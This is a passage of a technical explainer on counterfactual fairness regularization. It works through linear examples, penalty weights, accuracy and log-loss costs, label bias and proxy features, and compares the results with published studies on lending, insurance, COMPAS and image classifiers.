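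$$y = 0.5\,a + q + \varepsilon,$$

where a is the sensitive attribute, equal to 1 or −1 equally often, q is a person's qualification, which is independent of a, and ε is noise with an average of zero that depends on neither. The edit flips a and leaves q alone. The model predicts ba + cq and has to choose the coefficients b and c.

Qualification is the same in both members of a pair, so it cancels out of their difference. The penalty therefore gives the model no reason to move c away from its best value of 1. With c = 1, the average squared error is (0.5 − b)² plus the variance of the noise, which no model can remove. The two predictions of a pair are q + b and q − b, so they differ by 2b and the squared difference is 4b². Training minimizes

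$$(0.5-b)^2 + 4\lambda b^2.$$

Setting the derivative −2(0.5 − b) + 8λb to zero gives

$$b=\frac{0.5}{1+4\lambda}.$$

The counterfactual gap, measured here on the predictions themselves, is 2b. The added squared error, compared with ordinary training, is (0.5 − b)².

| λ (squared penalty) | Coefficient on a | Counterfactual gap | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
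| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A gap of G adds (1 − G)²/4 to the squared error, so equal reductions add more error as the gap shrinks. Reducing the gap from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.0625, and removing the other half adds 0.1875, three times as much. Reducing it from 1 to 0.9 adds 0.0025, while reducing it from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.0475, nineteen times as much.

The first reductions in the gap barely raise the error because ordinary training has already brought the error to its minimum, and a smooth curve is almost flat near its minimum. Moving b slightly away from 0.5 hardly changes the error but lowers the gap in proportion to the move. The same reasoning applies to log-loss or any other smooth loss, as long as the unpenalized model is at the minimum of that loss. It does not guarantee that accuracy will hold steady, because accuracy can jump when a score crosses the threshold.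 It also does not establish how far the gap can shrink in a particular dataset before the loss rises noticeably.

With an absolute penalty, training minimizes (0.5 − b)² + 2λ|b|, and the solution is

$$b=\max(0.5-\lambda,\;0).$$

The gap now falls linearly as λ increases and reaches zero at λ = 0.5, so larger weights have no further effect. With the squared penalty, the gap never reaches zero at a finite weight, because the penalty's gradient shrinks as b shrinks.

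Both penalties still lead to the same set of models. An absolute penalty with λ = 0.4 gives a coefficient of 0.1, a gap of 0.2 and an added error of 0.16, the same results as a squared penalty with λ = 1. In this example, the choice of formula affects only how far a given λ moves the model along the trade-off between gap and error. With many features and people whose gaps differ, the formula also affects whose disagreement shrinks first, as it did for the model that concentrated its shift on one applicant.

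### Training on the copies instead

A developer can also add the edited copies to the training data, each with its original's label, which Garg and colleagues call counterfactual augmentation. Unlike a penalty, augmentation assumes that the copy would have had the same outcome as the original. For applicant 1, it assumes that she would also have repaid had she been older, whereas a penalty requires only that her two scores match.

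In the linear example, augmentation reduces the coefficient on a to zero. Every copy has the opposite value of a and the same label, so a and the label are no longer associated in the enlarged dataset. If each copy has only a third of an original's weight, the coefficient is 0.25, the same as with a squared penalty at λ = 0.25.

Augmentation worked much less well on real comments. On non-toxic comments from an internet forum, Garg and colleagues measured a counterfactual gap on probabilities of 0.140 for an ordinary classifier, 0.127 with augmentation and 0.007 with logit pairing at λ = 1. On non-toxic sentences built from templates, augmentation raised the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. A likely reason is that a neural network can label both members of a pair correctly while being much more confident about one of them. Once both labels are right, removing that difference reduces ordinary log-loss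 only slightly, whereas logit pairing penalizes the difference directly.

### Removing information about the group

Adversarial removal is another neighbouring technique, and it uses no pairs. A current example is the model in Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, which makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples supplied with it, without any further training. The model turns each record into an internal representation, from which one output predicts the label and another predicts the sensitive attribute. The training loss is

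$$\mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat s, s),$$

where CE is the log-loss and s is the sensitive attribute. Written like this, the formula seems to reward the model for guessing the attribute. The output that does the guessing does learn to guess well. But on the way back to the shared representation, the method multiplies that part of the training signal by −1, so the representation changes in whatever way makes guessing harder.

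Kenfack and colleagues aim for equality between groups. Across 120 prediction tasks built from US census surveys, their method improved group fairness measures by 32–75% over the strongest comparable model, but reduced accuracy by 2–11%.

A model can hide group membership across a population and still give different predictions for the two members of a pair. Suppose a model predicts a × q, and q is spread evenly around zero. Both groups then have the same distribution of predictions, so nobody can guess a person's group from the prediction, but flipping a reverses the sign of every prediction. Conversely, when the edit changes only the age group, a model that relies entirely on tenure has a penalty of zero, yet an adversary can guess age from its predictions quite well. This is why Wasif and colleagues use both an adversary and a penalty.

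### Comparing a person with their neighbours

Zhao and Ng use real people instead of edited copies. For each person i, they find everyone within a chosen distance τ and give closer people more weight. They scale the weights P_ij to add up to 1 and take the weighted average of the predictions. The penalty is the average square of the residual

$$r_i = f(x_i)-\sum_j P_{ij}\,f(x_j).$$

Distance between the six applicants can be measured by tenure alone, with a limit of one year. Applicant 1 has two years of tenure, so her neighbours are applicant 2, with one year and a prediction of 0.73, and applicant 6, with three years and a prediction of 0.60. The average also includes her own prediction of 0.40. If it counts twice as much as each neighbour's, the average is 0.53 and her residual is −0.13, which means she scores lower than comparable people.

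Applicant 4 has eight years of tenure and no neighbour within a year of that, so his average includes only himself and his residual is zero. This zero is not evidence of whether the bank treats him fairly, so Zhao and Ng separately report how many people have neighbours. They also note that a residual depends on who else is in the dataset, so a person's score can change even when their own prediction does not.

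Besides drawing its comparisons from a different source, this measure differs from a counterfactual penalty in what it can miss. A model can score every young applicant harshly and still have small residuals if most of those applicants' neighbours are also young. Differences can also cancel. A person with a prediction of 0.5 and two equally close neighbours at 0.3 and 0.7 has a residual of zero, although neither neighbour is treated similarly. Zhao and Ng accept this in order to have a less restrictive rule that gives each individual a score. The older rule penalizes each pair of neighbours separately, in proportion to (f(x_i) − f(x_j))², so differences cannot cancel.

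The developer also has to choose whether to average the neighbours' logits or their probabilities. For two equally close neighbours with predictions of 0.50 and 0.99, averaging the probabilities gives 0.75, while averaging the logits and converting the result back gives 0.91. Zhao and Ng tried both methods and usually got similar results.

In their comparison on a dataset for predicting income, averaging did only slightly better than the pairwise rule. They picked settings at which about 18% of people had a prediction more than 0.005 away from their neighbours' average. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, was 73.7% with averaged probabilities and 73.5% with the pairwise penalty.

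### Why λ does not carry over between papers

A λ of 5 in one paper and 1 in another does not necessarily mean that the first developer cared more about consistency. In the linear example, λ = 0.4 and λ = 1 described the same model because one multiplied an absolute difference and the other a squared difference. Several other details also make λ values hard to compare across papers.

With some penalty formulas, the right λ depends on the units of the outcome. If a lender predicts incomes in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, squared errors and squared penalties both grow a millionfold, so the same λ has the same effect. An absolute penalty grows only a thousandfold, so λ has to be a thousand times larger to have the same effect.

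The size of the edit also affects how much the penalty weighs. In a linear model, shrinking every edit to one-fifth of its size, roughly as Wasif and colleagues do, has the same effect as dividing λ by 5 if the penalty is absolute and by 25 if it is squared.

The penalty's effective weight also depends on how many comments have copies. Garg and colleagues' training formula sums the task loss over all comments, but a comment without an identity word adds nothing to the penalty. If one comment in ten mentions a group, the average penalty per comment is a tenth of the average gap among the comments that have copies. A developer who instead divides the penalty by the number of pairs would need a λ one-tenth as large to get the same model.

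Some papers also define λ differently. Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Removing Direct Effects through Regularization*, penalize the direct effect of the sensitive attribute and minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{task loss}+\lambda\times\text{penalty}.$$

Their λ runs from 0 to 1. Dividing their formula by 1 − λ converts it to the usual one, with a penalty weight of λ/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.5 is equivalent to a weight of 1, and 0.9 to a weight of 9.

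These differences help explain why published weights differ so much. Kannan and colleagues found that weights from 0.5 to 1 worked on photographs of house numbers and that anything above 2 was no better than no penalty. Kenfack and colleagues, whose λ multiplies a log-loss for predicting the group, trained models with values from 0.1 to 25.

It makes more sense to compare methods by their results than by λ. Zhao and Ng state that the scale of λ depends on the penalty, and they compare methods at matched levels of inconsistency. Kher and colleagues train each method with several values of λ, plot predictive performance against counterfactual fairness, fit a line through each method's points and compare the areas under the lines. This avoids picking a favourable λ for one method, but an area can hide that one method is better at small gaps and another at large ones.

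### Raising the weight during training

Many training procedures do not apply the full weight from the start. A warm-up schedule begins at or near zero and raises the weight step by step, for example

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\max}\cdot\min(1,\;t/T),$$

where t is the current training step and T is the step at which the weight reaches its maximum. The reason is the risk of ending up with a constant model, like the one that gave every applicant the same 67% chance of repaying. An untrained network may already be close to such a model, and a heavy penalty in the first steps discourages it from moving away. With a warm-up, the network can learn to tell applicants apart before the penalty begins to restrict how it does so. A schedule also helps if the generator of the edited copies is learning at the same time, since its first copies are poor and enforcing agreement on them is pointless.

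In the linear example, a warm-up would change the course of training but not the solution it reaches, because the penalized loss has only one minimum. A neural network can reach different solutions depending on the course of training, and training can also stop before the full weight has had much effect. If the weight rises evenly from zero over the first half of training and then stays constant, its average is 75% of the maximum. Wasif and colleagues give λ as the maximum of a schedule, so their value is not equivalent to the same number applied from the first step.

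### Choosing λ on validation data

The developer has to choose λ before training, because training does not adjust it. The usual method is to train a model for each of several values and compare the models on validation data, which are records kept out of training. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, did this for car insurance premiums in two datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Their loss is the average squared error in predicted claims plus λ times the average squared difference between the prediction for a customer and the prediction for a copy of that customer with the other gender.

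They divided each dataset into five parts and trained five times for every λ, each time leaving out a different part for validation. They then plotted the average validation loss and the average absolute difference within pairs against λ, and picked a λ at which both were low. This gave λ = 1 for the dataset with 17,001 policies and λ = 5 for the one with 100,000, even though the formula and the kind of network were the same.

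Choosing a λ at which validation loss and disagreement are both low takes judgement. Validation loss alone would usually favour a very small λ, while disagreement alone would favour the largest one available. Somebody has to decide how much extra error to accept for a given reduction in disagreement, and it is better to write that down before looking at the curves. For instance, an insurer could choose the model with the least disagreement among those whose validation loss is within 1% of the best.

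Judging a model by fairness alone can favor one that predicts very poorly. Boonen and colleagues also searched for combinations of pricing models that did well on accuracy and three kinds of fairness at once. The search repeatedly found a solution with nearly perfect fairness and very poor accuracy, which they interpret as a model that charges everyone the same.

Their network also shows why the gap used to choose λ should come from the model that will set the prices. The network has shared lower layers and two outputs, one for real customers and one for edited copies, and the penalty compares the two. The output for copies appears nowhere else in the loss, so it can reduce the penalty by learning to reproduce the real customer's premium, without any change in how the other output responds to gender. A separate check suggests that this is not all that happened, because the median estimated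 effect of gender on premiums was closer to zero than for the other approaches. However, the effects varied more between customers than for the best alternative. A more direct check would feed both members of each pair through the output that sets the premium.

### A limit instead of a weight

A developer can instead fix the largest acceptable gap and minimize the task loss subject to it. Garg and colleagues define counterfactual fairness this way. A classifier satisfies their definition if

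$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\epsilon$$

for every input and every one of its edited copies, where ε is the permitted difference. They train with a fixed weight, though, so nothing in their training guarantees that a particular ε holds.

The penalty and the limit respond differently to the data. Suppose the sensitive attribute's coefficient in the label is β instead of 0.5. With a squared penalty and λ = 1, the model's coefficient is β/5, so the penalty removes 80% of the gap, whatever its original size. A limit of 0.2 instead fixes the size of the remaining gap.

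| β | Gap with no penalty | Gap with λ = 1 | Gap with a limit of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

When the attribute matters little, the limit has no effect, while the fixed weight still gives up some accuracy to shrink a gap that was already acceptable. When the attribute matters a lot, the fixed weight leaves a gap four times the limit. Meeting the limit then adds 3.61 to the squared error, compared with 2.56 for the fixed weight. A developer who sets a weight learns only afterwards how much disagreement remains, whereas one who sets a limit decides that in advance and learns afterwards how large a penalty it requires.

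Training can enforce a limit on the gap by raising λ when the gap is above the limit and lowering it when the gap is below. In the linear example with a squared penalty, a limit of 0.2 leads to λ = 1 when β is 0.5 and to λ = 4.75 when β is 2. Training therefore determines the weight, and a larger weight means the limit conflicts more with the task.

A limit is easier for a regulator to state and check than a λ, because "no more than five percentage points" means the same for every lender and a value of λ does not. The regulator still has to specify whether the limit applies to the average difference or to each person's. The six applicants' probabilities differ by 0.13 on average, so the bank's model would meet a limit of 0.15 on the average. It would fail the same limit applied to each person, as in Garg and colleagues' definition, because applicants 1 and 6 each have a difference of 0.20.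 A model that meets either limit on its training data may exceed it on new applicants, so the lender has to measure the difference again on records not used in training.

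## What agreement costs in accuracy and log-loss

Whether a developer sets a weight or a limit, closing the gap within pairs usually makes predictions worse. The argument that some cost is unavoidable has three premises:

1. The unrestricted model predicts as well as the available information allows.
2. The features that the edit changes carry information about the outcome that the rest of the file lacks.
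3. A model that agrees within every pair cannot use that information.

If all three hold, the best consistent model has a higher loss than the unrestricted one. But each of them can fail.

Real models rarely predict as well as the information allows. A model trained on a few hundred loan files may pick up a chance association between age and repayment. A penalty that suppresses the association can lower the loss on new applicants, so a small penalty weight sometimes improves validation results.

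The edited features may also add no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. If age group makes no difference to repayment among applicants with the same background, the best model already gives both members of a pair the same prediction. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) cites a similar result by Menon and Williamson, who showed that a model can achieve the highest possible accuracy and fairness together only if the sensitive attribute and the outcome are independent.

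A model whose predictions must agree may still be able to use information about age, depending on the edit. If the edit flips only age group, the model can still infer much about age from tenure, so it loses only the predictive information that age adds to tenure. The effect on accuracy also depends on the fairness criterion. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, argue that causal fairness almost always reduces accuracy, although other researchers have reported little or no reduction. Plecko and Bareinboim point out that those researchers often used equalised odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. Where outcomes are easy to predict, that criterion may hardly reduce accuracy.

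The argument also assumes that the bank measures loss on correctly recorded outcomes in the population where it will use the model. Much of the dispute over whether agreement really worsens accuracy and log-loss is about this assumption.

### The best model that agrees within every pair

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, derive the smallest possible cost of full agreement. They assume that the sensitive attribute has two values and is independent of a person's background U. They also assume that, within each group, background and features determine each other exactly, so everyone has exactly one edited copy. If f* is the best unrestricted model, the best consistent one is

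$$f_{CF}(x,a)=p_a\,f^*(x,a)+p_{a'}\,f^*(x',a'),$$

where x′ is the edited copy, a′ is the other group, and p_a and p_a′ are the two groups' shares of the population.

A consistent model must give the same prediction to everyone with the same background, whichever group they belong to. Under squared error or log-loss, the best such prediction is their average outcome. This equals the average of the two groups' mean outcomes at that background, weighted by group size.

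Suppose 0.40 and 0.60 were the best possible estimates for applicant 1 and her older copy. If the two predictions had to match, both would be 0.50 with two age groups of equal size. If 80% of applicants were 25 or over, both would be 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.56. Applicant 1's prediction would then move by 0.16 and her older copy's by only 0.04, so predictions for the smaller group would lose more accuracy.

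Zhou and colleagues also give the cost. Let p be one group's share of the population, and let m₁(U) and m₀(U) be the average outcomes in the two groups for people with background U. Full agreement raises the squared error by at least

$$p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_U\big[(m_1(U)-m_0(U))^2\big]$$

and the log-loss by at least I(A; Y | U). This is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which knowing someone's group lowers the log-loss once their background is known.

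The first formula gives the right answer for the linear example. The groups are equal in size, so p(1 − p) is 0.25, and people in different groups with the same qualification differ by 1 in expected outcome. The product is 0.25, which matches the added error at an infinite λ. For two groups of equal size, the log-loss formula is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the best predictions in each pair. For applicant 1, that divergence is about 0.02.

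Under these assumptions, no penalty formula or choice of λ can achieve full agreement with a smaller increase in error, but partial agreement can add much less error. Zhou and colleagues mixed the consistent model's predictions with an ordinary model's. If both models are the best of their kind, the squared error rises as it did in the linear example, so removing half the gap adds only a quarter of the error that removing all of it would add.

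Errors in the edited copies reduce both agreement and accuracy. Suppose the best prediction changes by at most 0.05 per year of tenure, and the copies' tenure is wrong by at most two years. Under Zhou and colleagues' bounds, an average gap of up to 0.10 could remain. With equal groups and a true gap of 0.20 in every pair, squared error could rise by up to 0.0125, on top of the 0.01 increase from enforcing agreement with correct copies. In their simulations, averaging predicted better than two earlier methods when the copies contained random errors. When every copy had about the same error in the same direction, averaging still predicted best, but the earlier methods were fairer.

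The assumption that everyone has exactly one copy is also strong. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) drop it in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. In their example, a school predicts next year's grades from coursework. Students of equal ability can do different coursework because of chance events, such as a distracting neighbour. The best fair prediction depends on a student's rank among students of the same gender and ability. A girl whose predicted grade is at the 70th percentile for girls of her ability gets the average of the 70th-percentile predictions for girls and boys of that ability, weighted by group size. If the two groups' predictions always differ by a constant d, the added squared error is at most p(1 − p)d², which has the same form as Zhou and colleagues' formula. The method still assumes that the school can work out ability from a student's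 features and gender.

### Accuracy can stay flat while log-loss rises

Suppose two groups of equal size are identical except for the sensitive attribute, and the positive outcome occurs in 90% of one and 70% of the other. An unrestricted model predicts 0.9 and 0.7, while a consistent one predicts 0.8 for everyone. The table compares this case with one where the rates are 60% and 40%.

| Positive rates | Common prediction | Accuracy: separate → common | Log-loss: separate → common | Squared error: separate → common |
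|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.468 → 0.500 | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.673 → 0.693 | 0.24 → 0.25 |

If positive outcomes occur at rates of 0.9 in one group and 0.7 in the other, both models predict a positive outcome for everyone, so they are equally accurate. If the rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the unrestricted model predicts a positive outcome for the first group and a negative one for the second. The consistent model has to make the same prediction for both groups, so it is right only half the time.

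Log-loss rises by 0.032 in the case where accuracy stays flat and by 0.020 in the other. Squared error rises by 0.01 in both cases because the increase depends only on the difference between the rates. The same difference raises log-loss more when the rates are close to 0 or 1.

Even when accuracy at a 50% threshold is unchanged, the common prediction can hurt a bank that uses the probabilities in another way. A bank that sets interest rates by risk would charge both groups for a 20% risk of default, although their actual risks are 10% and 30%. A bank that requires an 85% chance of repayment would approve the whole first group under separate predictions but nobody under the common one.

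### How much each causal route costs

Plecko and Bareinboim break down the total loss in predictive performance to show how much comes from removing each effect of the sensitive attribute. The three effects are the direct effect, the indirect effect through mediators, and the spurious effect, which comes from features that are associated with the attribute but not caused by it.

They train a separate model for every combination of removed routes. A penalty pushes the average effect along each removed route towards zero and keeps the effects along the other routes at the size they have in the recorded outcomes. They search for a penalty weight λ large enough that statistical tests no longer detect a violation. They then measure the increase in loss from removing each route, and the increases along any sequence of removals add up to the total increase.

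How much the loss rises when an effect is removed depends on the order of removal. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.40, which rises to 0.43 without the direct effect, 0.45 without the indirect effect and 0.52 without either. Removing the direct effect adds 0.03 if it is removed first and 0.07 if it is removed second, while removing the indirect effect adds 0.05 or 0.09. Plecko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which gives 0.05 for the direct effect and 0.07 for the indirect effect. This average is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory of each contributor's share of a joint result.

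They then divide the average reduction in the gap between the groups' mean predictions by the average increase in loss. If removing the direct effect narrows the gap by 0.10 on average and increases loss by 0.05, the ratio is 0.10/0.05 = 2. A higher ratio means the gap narrows more per unit of added loss.

One of their datasets comes from COMPAS, a tool used in Florida to predict whether defendants will reoffend within two years. The sensitive attribute is race, the mediators are the charge and past offences, and the associated features are age and sex. They measure predictive quality by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

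| Effect removed | Average loss of AUROC | Average reduction in group difference |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | about 12% | 5% |
| Spurious | 6% | 3% |
| Direct | negligible | not stated |

Removing the indirect effect narrows the group difference most, but removing the spurious effect has a better ratio, about 0.5 compared with 0.4. On census data about salaries, with gender as the attribute, removing the direct effect had the best ratio. The ratio doesn't show which routes are unfair, since removing an unfair route may hurt predictions more than removing a legitimate one.

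These performance losses also can't be compared directly with Zhou and colleagues' minimum. In a linear model, removing the direct and indirect effects separately means ignoring both age and tenure. Counterfactual fairness discards less information here, because it lets a bank use tenure after subtracting the part that age explains.

### Would everyone prefer a different policy?

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* argues that causal fairness rules can leave everyone worse off by their own standards, which would remove one reason a higher loss might be acceptable. In the paper's simulation of 100,000 college applicants, the college sees only race and test scores, and its stakeholders all value graduation and, to varying degrees, diversity. For each causal fairness rule tested, another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and more students from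 the disadvantaged group than the rule did. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, such a policy exists for almost every possible population when the rule is counterfactual fairness or one of several related rules.

In the simulation, counterfactual fairness forces the college to admit applicants by lottery, with equal chances whatever their test scores. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have the same chance as the average of her possible copies in the other group. None of those copies can have a higher chance than hers, so they must all have the same chance as her to match that average. If she could have had any test score in the other group, her copies include everyone in it, so that whole group shares her chance. Everyone in her own group must also match the average of their copies in the other group, so they have the same chance too.

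The lottery depends on each applicant having many possible counterfactual copies. Under Zhou and colleagues' assumptions, each applicant has only one, and the college can still use whatever the file reveals about background. For example, if race shifted every test score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the rule by setting the two groups' admission thresholds apart by that amount. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* considers such uniform shifts unrealistic. Most real files probably fall between these extremes, so the loss in performance depends heavily on how much the files reveal about background.

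The claim that everyone would prefer another policy also applies only to people who judge policies by graduation and diversity. Someone who believes that race should never affect an applicant's chances, whatever the results, may still prefer the fairness rule. The paper recommends including diversity in the objective and choosing the policy with the best expected results. It concedes that estimating those results and finding out what people value would be difficult.

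### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

The measured drop in accuracy can be misleading if the labels are biased. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the COMPAS analysis used re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, a consistent model can look inaccurate because it does not predict that difference in policing.

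The earlier example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose the recorded rates are still 0.9 and 0.7, so the unrestricted model predicts those values and the consistent model predicts 0.8. The table gives each model's log-loss on the true outcomes.

| True rates | Separate predictions | Common prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.468 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

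If the labels are right, agreement makes predictions worse. If both true rates are 0.8, agreement improves predictions even though it appears to make them worse. If both are 0.9 and the records undercount only the second group, agreement still helps, but it spreads the error across both groups instead of removing it. In that case, a model trained on correct labels would have a log-loss of 0.325.

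In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) added a simulated sensitive attribute to an income dataset and introduced label errors in one group. The counterfactually fair model was less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased labels (77.0% versus 82.8%) but more accurate on the correct labels (82.0% versus 80.3%). A model trained on correct labels reached 86.7%. The researchers caution that no simple condition guarantees an improvement, because the result depends on how the errors arise.

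Biased labels can also hide growing unfairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline parts of images after corrupting some of the training outlines for one group. When the share of corrupted outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups appeared to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels, but it grew from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against clean ones.

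Leininger and colleagues extend the argument to outcomes that are recorded correctly but result from past discrimination. They imagine a fair world in which the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, and show that fairness and accuracy do not conflict there. They then adjust real mortgage data to approximate that world and find that a fairness constraint no longer reduces performance. This matches Zhou and colleagues' formula, in which the loss in performance is zero once the attribute makes no difference.

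For a bank, incorrect records and unjust causes of default are different problems. When applicants default because prejudiced employers would not hire them, as in the earlier example, the records are correct and the bank loses money. Predictions suited to a fair world will not recover those loans. There may still be good reasons to lend, but somebody has to bear the losses. If the records wrongly list repaid loans as defaults, agreement may improve the bank's predictions, as in the table.

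### When the link does not hold elsewhere

Even correct labels can exaggerate the loss of accuracy if the sensitive attribute predicts the outcome only in the training data. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) studied whether a model could predict the helpfulness of product reviews without relying on their sentiment. In the training data, 70% of reviews with one sentiment were helpful, compared with 30% of those with the other. In one test set these rates were 20% and 80%, and the ordinary model did worse than chance. Models trained with a suitable penalty were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set, but their accuracy fell less when the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed. The penalty compared the distributions of predictions for the two kinds of review rather than individual pairs.

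The way a dataset was collected can also create a link that does not exist in the wider population. In an example from Anthis and Veitch, lab tests may be more common both among people with a disease and among people of higher socioeconomic status, so a dataset of people who had tests can show a misleading association between status and disease. When they simulated this kind of selection, the fair model was 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on the selected data but 1.0 point more accurate on the full population. They prove that the best fair model for the selected data is also the best model of any kind for the full population if the overall rate of the outcome is the same in both.

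Both papers' strongest results require the association between attribute and outcome to be "purely spurious", meaning that once the attribute is known, only features it does not influence help to predict the outcome. That is doubtful for loans. If longer tenure itself makes repayment more likely, the extra tenure that comes with age helps prediction in every population, but a consistent model discards it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that consistent models can exclude such information. A bank can look for evidence of this by comparing the consistent and unrestricted models on applicants from other regions and later years. If the unrestricted model keeps its advantage on outcomes that the bank trusts, the consistent model is probably discarding useful information.

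## Agreement within pairs and equality between groups

A model can give both members of every pair the same prediction and still treat groups very differently. It can also treat groups equally while giving different predictions within every pair. Garg and colleagues show both cases with two identity terms that never appear in the same contexts. Suppose that on some forum "Buddhist" appears only in comments about food and "deaf" only in comments about films, and that half the comments of each kind are toxic.

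One classifier labels every real comment correctly but mislabels any comment where a term appears in the other context. Both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so the equalised odds gap is zero. Swapping the terms puts each one in the other context, so every decision flips. A second classifier ignores the identity term and labels every film comment correctly and every food comment wrongly. Swapping the terms flips no decisions, but the true positive rate is 100% for one group and 0% for the other, the largest possible gap.

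Real forums are less extreme, but topics and groups often go together. The topic then predicts the group, and the edit leaves it alone.

### A proxy outside the edit

The earlier linear example shows what a penalty does with such a feature. Without the qualification term, the label is y = 0.5a + ε. A proxy r, also 1 or −1, matches a for 90% of people, which gives a correlation of 0.8, and has no effect of its own on y. The edit flips a and leaves r alone, and the model predicts ba + dr. The proxy cancels out of the pair's difference, so training minimizes

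$$(0.5-b)^2-1.6\,(0.5-b)\,d+d^2+4\lambda b^2,$$

leaving out the noise. For any b, the best d is 0.8(0.5 − b), so the proxy picks up 80% of whatever reliance the model withdraws from a. Solving for b gives 0.18/(0.36 + 4λ), and the groups' average scores differ by 2b + 1.6d.

| λ | Coefficient on a | Coefficient on r | Counterfactual gap (on predictions) | Difference in average score | Added squared error |
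|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.076 |
| infinite | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.090 |

The counterfactual gap goes to zero, but 64% of the difference between groups remains. For a correlation of ρ, the remaining share is ρ². Decisions can look even more unequal. If a bank approves everyone with a positive score, its decisions depend only on r once λ exceeds about 0.11. The flip rate is then zero, but the bank approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

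The proxy also reduces the loss of accuracy from agreement. Full agreement adds 0.09 to the squared error, compared with 0.25 when the model has no proxy. A developer who sees the gap close with little loss of accuracy should therefore check whether the model is using a proxy.

If the edit also flips r, someone whose proxy was typical of her group becomes typical of the other group. The pair's predictions are then ba + dr and its negative, so the model can bring them together only by shrinking both toward zero. The best model ignores r and sets b to 0.5/(1 + 4λ). The counterfactual gap and the difference between groups both equal 1/(1 + 4λ), which is 0.5 at λ = 0.25 and 0.2 at λ = 1. As λ grows, both approach zero and the added error approaches the full 0.25.

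The right edit depends on why r and a are correlated. If a influences r, as youth influences renting, an edit that leaves r unchanged misses part of the unfairness. If r and a only share a cause, leaving r unchanged is correct, and a model that relies on r can be counterfactually fair even when its average scores differ greatly between groups.

### Hair length in photographs

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, measured this kind of substitution. Their classifiers predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. An image-editing model changes features such as facial hair and jawline to those of the other sex. Hair length is correlated with sex, but a beard does not cause short hair, so a correct edit leaves hair length unchanged. Human annotators checked 720 edited test photographs and kept 230.

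| Training | Accuracy | Flip rate, sex edited | Equalised odds gap | Flip rate, hair length edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Consistency penalty | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| Distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

With the penalty, the classifier relied less on sex and more on hair length. The equalised odds gap rose only slightly, so it is safer to conclude only that it did not shrink. The results were similar for smile detection on a second set of photographs, where the flip rate fell from 18.1% to 9.2% and the gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points. In a third test, Jung and colleagues added two kinds of visual noise to images, one as the sensitive attribute and one as its proxy, and varied how often they occurred together. The penalty kept the flip rate low throughout, but the equalised odds gap widened as the correlation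 rose.

They also prove that if a classifier is counterfactually fair, its equalised odds gap cannot exceed the largest change in its predictions when only the proxy changes. Their remedy, the distillation in the table, starts from an ordinary classifier, which relies less on hair length because it can use sex directly. They average that classifier's internal representations of the two photographs in a pair and train a new classifier to match the average for both photographs. This made the gap between groups much smaller, with some loss of accuracy and of agreement within pairs.

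Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) found a similar split in text classifiers. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, methods aimed at agreement within pairs or at equality between groups reduced bias on the measure they targeted, but not necessarily on the other. Combining the two kinds of method reduced bias on both. Garg and colleagues' penalty also had mixed effects on group fairness.

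### Is counterfactual fairness basically demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are almost the same and give a proof in each direction.

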